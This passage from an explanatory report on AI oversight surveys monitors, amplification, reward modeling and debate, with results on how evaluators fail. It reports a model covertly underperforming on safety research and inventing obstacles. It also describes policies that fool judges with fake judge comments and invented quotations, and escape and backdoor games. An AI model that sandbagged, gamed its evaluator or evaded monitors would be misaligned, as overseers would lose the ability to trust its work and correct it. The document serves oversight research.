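Monitors can also miss unwanted behavior that nobody designed as an attack on them. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research.

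The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases.

Such behavior may be hard to catch partly because failure was normal on these tasks. The model left about 84% of the items incomplete even when the work was supposedly about capabilities, so one more abandoned solution would not look suspicious. Comparing matched tasks made the difference measurable.

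This case is not enough to estimate how often monitors miss bad outputs. Calculating a false acceptance rate requires the total number of bad outputs, including those that nobody noticed. If a monitor flags 20 cases in a month, they could be nearly all of the bad outputs or a tiny fraction. OpenAI's staff had noticed this behavior, but a failure that escapes both the staff and the monitors never appears in a report. Companies have the same problem with outside attackers, because those who succeed have little reason to tell anyone. A contest is less realistic than a product in use, but it records every attempt, so its organizers can count the attacks that the filters missed.

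## What this means for oversight that relies on a stronger judge

Most product filters screen a model that has finished training. Plans for overseeing more capable AI usually also use the evaluator during training, where the producer gets far more attempts and learns from the verdicts. These plans differ in how much they depend on the evaluator remaining stronger than the producer.

### Where the schemes need a stronger evaluator

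*Iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano proposed, is meant to keep the overseer smarter than the model it is training at every stage. At first a person oversees a weak model. As the model improves, the person consults several copies of it, for example by giving each copy one part of a hard question, and this team trains the next version. By the end the person does very little, and the overseer is mostly a group of copies. Christiano hopes the overseer will always stay ahead because several copies working together should be more capable than one.

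The scheme relies on that lead in every round, but how severely training tests it depends on the version. In the imitation version, the next model learns to reproduce the team's answers, so training doesn't reward it for a bad answer that the team would have accepted. In the reinforcement version, the team scores the model's answers, and every training step reinforces whatever scores well, even if the answer is bad.

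*Recursive reward modeling* begins with a reward model trained on people's ratings. Developers use it to train a first model, then have that model help people rate a second model's work on harder tasks. Someone rating a large program, for instance, could ask one assistant to test it and another to summarize it. The scheme assumes that people with assistants can judge work they couldn't judge alone, and that the reward model reproduces their judgments accurately.

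A simpler plan uses the previous generation of model as the judge, but the judge can lose its lead over the policy during training. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, while a policy rewarded only by that judge peaked at 72.6%. Developers can also use a trusted model to monitor a more capable one already in use. That monitor faces much less optimization, as long as its verdicts don't feed back into training.

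| Scheme | Evaluator | Optimization against the evaluator | Chances to correct the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification by imitation | A person with copies of the current model | None directly | Each round has a new team, but errors can carry over |
| Iterated amplification by reinforcement | The same | At every training step | The same |
| Recursive reward modeling | A reward model trained on assisted human ratings | At every training step | People can add ratings during training |
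| Previous-generation judge | A frozen model | At every training step | Usually only between training runs |
| Trusted monitor | A model that screens outputs in use | Little, unless its verdicts reach the producer or its training | At any time, if someone finds what it missed |

### The case that producers will exploit their evaluators

The 2023 FAR.AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that many of these oversight schemes will fail if their evaluators are as easy to exploit as other machine-learning systems. It rates the risk by whether the system being evaluated can exploit the evaluator and whether it has an incentive to do so.

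| Approach | Ability to exploit the evaluator | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Recursive reward modeling and debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

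A producer has a strong incentive to fool the evaluator when the evaluator's verdict is the training signal, because training then directly rewards doing so. Its ability to fool the evaluator depends on its computing resources and what it can learn about the evaluator. Amplification rates high on this ability because a model that works with copies of itself is well placed to know their weaknesses. But the model has a reason to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail. The remaining danger is that one bad answer to a small question could corrupt every answer that builds on it.

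A model isn't trained directly to fool an auditing tool, such as one that inspects its internals. The incentive to fool the tool is still moderate, because developers may use its results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. If they keep adjusting until the tool finds nothing wrong, they are optimizing against it themselves.

These ratings are the essay's judgments, not measurements. Later experiments support the high rating for training against a judge, since every judge in Wang's twelve pairings got worse. But a single rating for a whole approach doesn't show the large differences between judges. No policy exploited the half-billion-parameter specialist that Lyu and colleagues tested, though it was under the same kind of pressure.

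The essay also gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI becomes capable enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Given those odds, FAR.AI prefers to look for schemes that still work when the evaluator has flaws.

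### Three replies

Some safety researchers reply that oversight can still work with a fragile judge, but that training will require more human ratings. The reward model only has to be right about the kind of output that the current policy produces, not every possible output. If people rate a fresh sample often enough, the reward model can learn about each new trick soon after the policy starts using it. Larger models have tended to need fewer examples, so the number of ratings required could fall. Developers can also penalize the policy for moving far from its original behavior, which gives them more time to collect ratings. And a policy that has learned to fool its reward model is usually a worse product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem early.

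Defenders of FAR.AI's position answer that correction could take an enormous amount of work if almost every trick needs its own. They expect training for superhuman performance to need many more steps than training that only brings out skills a model already has, and people may not be able to rate samples fast enough. They also worry that a policy rewarded for fooling the judge might respond to a correction by fooling it more skillfully.

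Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 bad responses to stop an attack on their reward models, but in Go, KataGo went through nine rounds of correction and still lost to newly trained adversaries. The reply also assumes that people recognize bad work when they see it. That is reasonable for school arithmetic, where anyone who checked the sums would catch most of the errors that Wang's judges accepted, but less so for a long proof or a large program. Collecting more ratings won't help if the ratings are wrong.

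A second reply applies to amplification, where the overseer consists of copies of the model and so should have all the information that the model has. This would remove the main obstacle in the informed oversight problem, where the producer has information that the overseer lacks. If the overseer can't confidently judge a model, it can reject that model and have it retrained to be easier to understand. Training also changes a model gradually, so the overseer could search back through earlier versions to find the last acceptable one.

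The training algorithm can find flaws that neither the model nor the overseer knows about. Zhou's experiment tests this fairly directly, because the model judged its own answers, so judge and producer had the same knowledge. Yet the model came to accept nearly all of its answers, most of which were wrong. The judge was a single copy with no room to reason, so it was far from an amplified overseer. When Zhou made the judge solve each problem before using the policy's answer, it accepted almost no wrong ones. Relevant knowledge helps only if the procedure makes the overseer use it, and having a team of copies split up a question and work through the parts might ensure that.

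Christiano, who described the informed oversight problem, thought it plausible that a sufficiently powerful overseer could manage a weak agent in practice. The theoretical examples depend on one-way functions and similar constructions, which a weak agent may have no reason to use. The jailbreak experiments of Panfilov and colleagues support his view for attackers that rely on persuasion and have few attempts. The Go results are evidence against it, because a novice-level program with a great deal of practice beat a superhuman one. A large lead therefore seems to protect against a weak agent that tries a few times, but reinforcement learning gives even a weak agent thousands of tries.

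### What a lead is worth

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify the value of an overseer's ability by treating oversight as a game between rated players. They call the overseer the Guard and the model it oversees the Houdini. Nearly every model played both roles against all the others and received a separate rating for each role. As in chess, the ratings predict the result:

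P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

Here *E*<sub>G</sub> is the Guard's rating and *E*<sub>H</sub> is the Houdini's. A Guard 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance of winning.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating *g* on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two replies is better. They fitted a curve with up to three parts. Below some level *g*₁, a model is too weak to play, and small improvements make no difference. Above *g*₁, its rating in the game rises in a straight line,

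*E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁)

where *E*₁ is the rating of a model that can barely play and α is the number of rating points in the game that each point of general ability adds. Above a second level, *g*₂, the curve is flat again because the model already plays perfectly.

All three parts appeared in a simple test in which two players take turns counting aloud, each saying one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Once a model has worked this out, more intelligence won't improve its play.

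The four oversight games are more complicated. The table's last column gives the estimated success rate when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points *higher* than the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who benefits from greater general ability | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden killer among them | Both, but the overseers more | 13.5% |
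| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | An auditor spots a flaw hidden in a program | Mostly the model that hides the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | Mostly the monitor | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time, so the figure for debate is hardly better than the others. In the backdoor game, more capable models wrote more working backdoors because they were better at programming, but each working backdoor was no more likely to get past the auditor.

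The success rates already assume the best possible use of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that α is 1 for both roles, that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two models are equally capable, and that the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each of two steps and wins each with a probability of 76%, which gives 58% overall, only slightly better than direct oversight. A third step lowers the total to 56%. Engels and colleagues note in a summary of their paper that with a gap of about 1,000 points, success falls to nearly zero in three of the four games.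 In debate it levels off at about 50%, the rate for guessing.

They did not study overseers stronger than the model being overseen. They assume that a trusted model with such a lead needs no special scheme, but the Go results and the experiments with frozen judges call that assumption into question. Their formula can still be used to estimate the effect of a lead. A lead of *L* points multiplies the overseer's odds by 10^(α*L*/400). If α is again 1 and an overseer catches 90% of bad outputs from a model of its own ability, a lead of 100 points would raise this to 94%. A lead of 274 points, the full range of the models in the study (from a small Llama model to the version of ChatGPT current in early 2025), would raise it to about 98%. Missing only one bad output in 10,000 would take a lead of around 1,200 points.

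The lead helps less when α is smaller. In the backdoor game, the auditors' α was close to zero, so using a more capable auditor would barely help.

These figures are also for a single game. Engels and colleagues instructed models to be deceptive but did not train them against the overseer. An overseer that misses 2.2% of bad outputs has about a 90% chance of accepting at least one of 100 if its errors are independent. A modest lead can therefore be useful to a monitor that checks a few bad outputs, but it is much less useful to a judge that supplies a training reward.

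### Adding a critic

Developers can give the judge a capable assistant instead of using a stronger judge. In *debate*, a critic argues against the generator's answer, and the judge reads both sides. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both roles on competition mathematics. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a short critique. The judge, a smaller frozen model, voted eight times on whether the solution was right. If six votes favored the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

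| Training method | Policy's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training on the judge's verdicts instead of the truth. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell with the judge alone. This stability matters because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

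Without a critic, the generator learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator did not learn to do this, and the judge kept checking solutions step by step.

Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a trick that works on one question often works on many, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

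More argument can, up to a point, make up for a weaker judge. A second experiment weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. One critique was then no longer enough to keep its verdicts accurate, but when the generator could also reply to the critique, the policy became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and one critique. The extra round made no difference with the normal judge.

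The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, its critiques grew until it won almost every time, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critiques contained capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. When the judge was weak, they contained invented quotations. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. This hypothesis is consistent with most of the training runs against frozen judges.

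The judge fared worse when Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to debate mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge (*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*). In one version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer respond, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the problem developed more slowly and was less severe, but it still occurred.

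The generator's solutions nevertheless became more accurate, and with the weaker judge they improved more than without a critic. A correct solution was presumably still the most likely to be accepted, even if its chances were low. The critic in effect replaced false acceptances with false alarms, which give a generator less to exploit. Developers would normally use only the generator's solution after training, so a dishonest critic is tolerable if it makes the solutions better. But these results come from a single run of each method, and a model can't keep learning indefinitely from a judge that rejects most correct answers.

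Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 model had nearly mastered these problems before training began. If few solutions contained real errors, the critic may have had to invent some. The critic also had the last word, which probably contributed.

Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest when critics help. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used no training, but selected the most convincing of up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions. When the judge had no critic, this selection raised the share of answers it accepted but lowered accuracy. Adding a round of criticism removed the effect. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved a weaker judge's decisions only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. Some of the judges that didn't benefit summarized the critic's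 argument instead of engaging with it.

A critic also can't correct every kind of flaw. In a 2025 experiment based on the party game Codenames, a language model gave a one-word clue, and a simple program guessed words in order of how closely they matched it, stopping when it hit a forbidden word. The score was the number of target words guessed by then. The researchers built deliberate flaws into some of the overseers that predicted this score. They also ran versions that gave the model extra reward for fooling the overseer, to find weaknesses that ordinary training might miss.

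| Overseer | Average true score, ordinary reward | Average true score, extra reward for fooling the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Ignores two of the four forbidden words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| The same, with a critic | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Underestimates the danger of two forbidden words, with a critic | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The overseer that ignored two words estimated the average score to be at least 4.0 in both cases. A critic protected this overseer almost completely by pointing out a word it had missed. Pointing out words helped the biased overseer less, because it already looked at them but misjudged them. Each result comes from one training run, and real flaws are harder to define. Still, rewarding a model for fooling the overseer is a useful test of any scheme before developers rely on it.

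Debate also requires both players to really try to win. Kenton and colleagues note that two models that already had their own aims could cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Conditions for relying on a judge

If an evaluator has flaws that remain despite its ability and a critic's help, developers have to limit how much a producer can gain by exploiting them. The most direct way is to optimize less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose and then fell as optimization continued, so a shorter training run can keep most of the benefit. Imitation avoids the problem almost entirely, but FAR.AI points out that it can't take a model much beyond human performance.

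How long a policy can safely train against the same judge depends on the judge. Lyu and colleagues found that a policy usually came to rely on a flaw in the judge after collecting a few hundred rewards for exploiting it. A policy that earns two such rewards per training step would reach 300 after 150 steps. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, developers who correct or replace the judge before the policy collects that many rewards may prevent it from relying on the flaw.

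Corrections have to continue as the policy changes. When Kenton and colleagues used a frozen critic instead of one that trained alongside the generator, debate did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. Developers could also train the policy for a while, have people rate its new outputs, correct the judge, and then restart from the version of the policy saved before that stretch of training, repeating this until people approved of the result. The final policy would then never have earned a reward for the behavior that people caught. If every stretch took three attempts, training would require about three times as much computation. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works against a strong optimizer.

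Developers also need a check that the producer has never trained against. Training scores can't provide one, because they rise whether the producer is improving or fooling the judge. People could instead determine which answers are correct in a random sample of those the judge accepted. Suppose 10% of accepted answers are wrong early in training and 20% later. A sample of 200 answers from each stage would usually reveal the change, since the difference is nearly three times the expected sampling error.

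Using a larger model for this check is risky, because tricks learned against one judge can also fool another. The policy that learned to refuse requests also fooled GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in its training. The check also loses its independence if developers use it to choose between models. If 20 models are each tested on 200 problems, and each has a true accuracy of 85%, the best of the 20 scores will be almost five percentage points too high on average, by chance. A final test on new problems would correct this.

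Where the task permits, the producer should have to supply evidence that the judge can check. A completed Sudoku or a formal proof removes most of the need for a strong judge. For ordinary work, developers can ask for sources and tests, or have the judge solve the problem itself before using the producer's answer. But the evidence has to cover the property being judged. Passing the original tests did not show that a program was free of backdoors in the study by Engels and colleagues, because the game required the backdoored programs to pass them too.

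Changing how solutions are presented is a poor substitute for giving the judge evidence. Kenton and colleagues had the generator write its solutions in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, but its accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell faster. Having the judge compare two solutions also failed, and the generator learned to fool it sooner.

The judge should be able to abstain. If its eight votes split five to three, developers could withhold the reward and send the answer to a person. In a run like Wang's, with 64 answers per step for 150 steps, referring 5% of answers would mean 480 human checks. The benefit depends on what happens to those answers, though. Early debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone. Abstention also can't help when the judge is confidently wrong, as KataGo was about its rings, so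 some of the human checks have to go to answers the judge was sure about.
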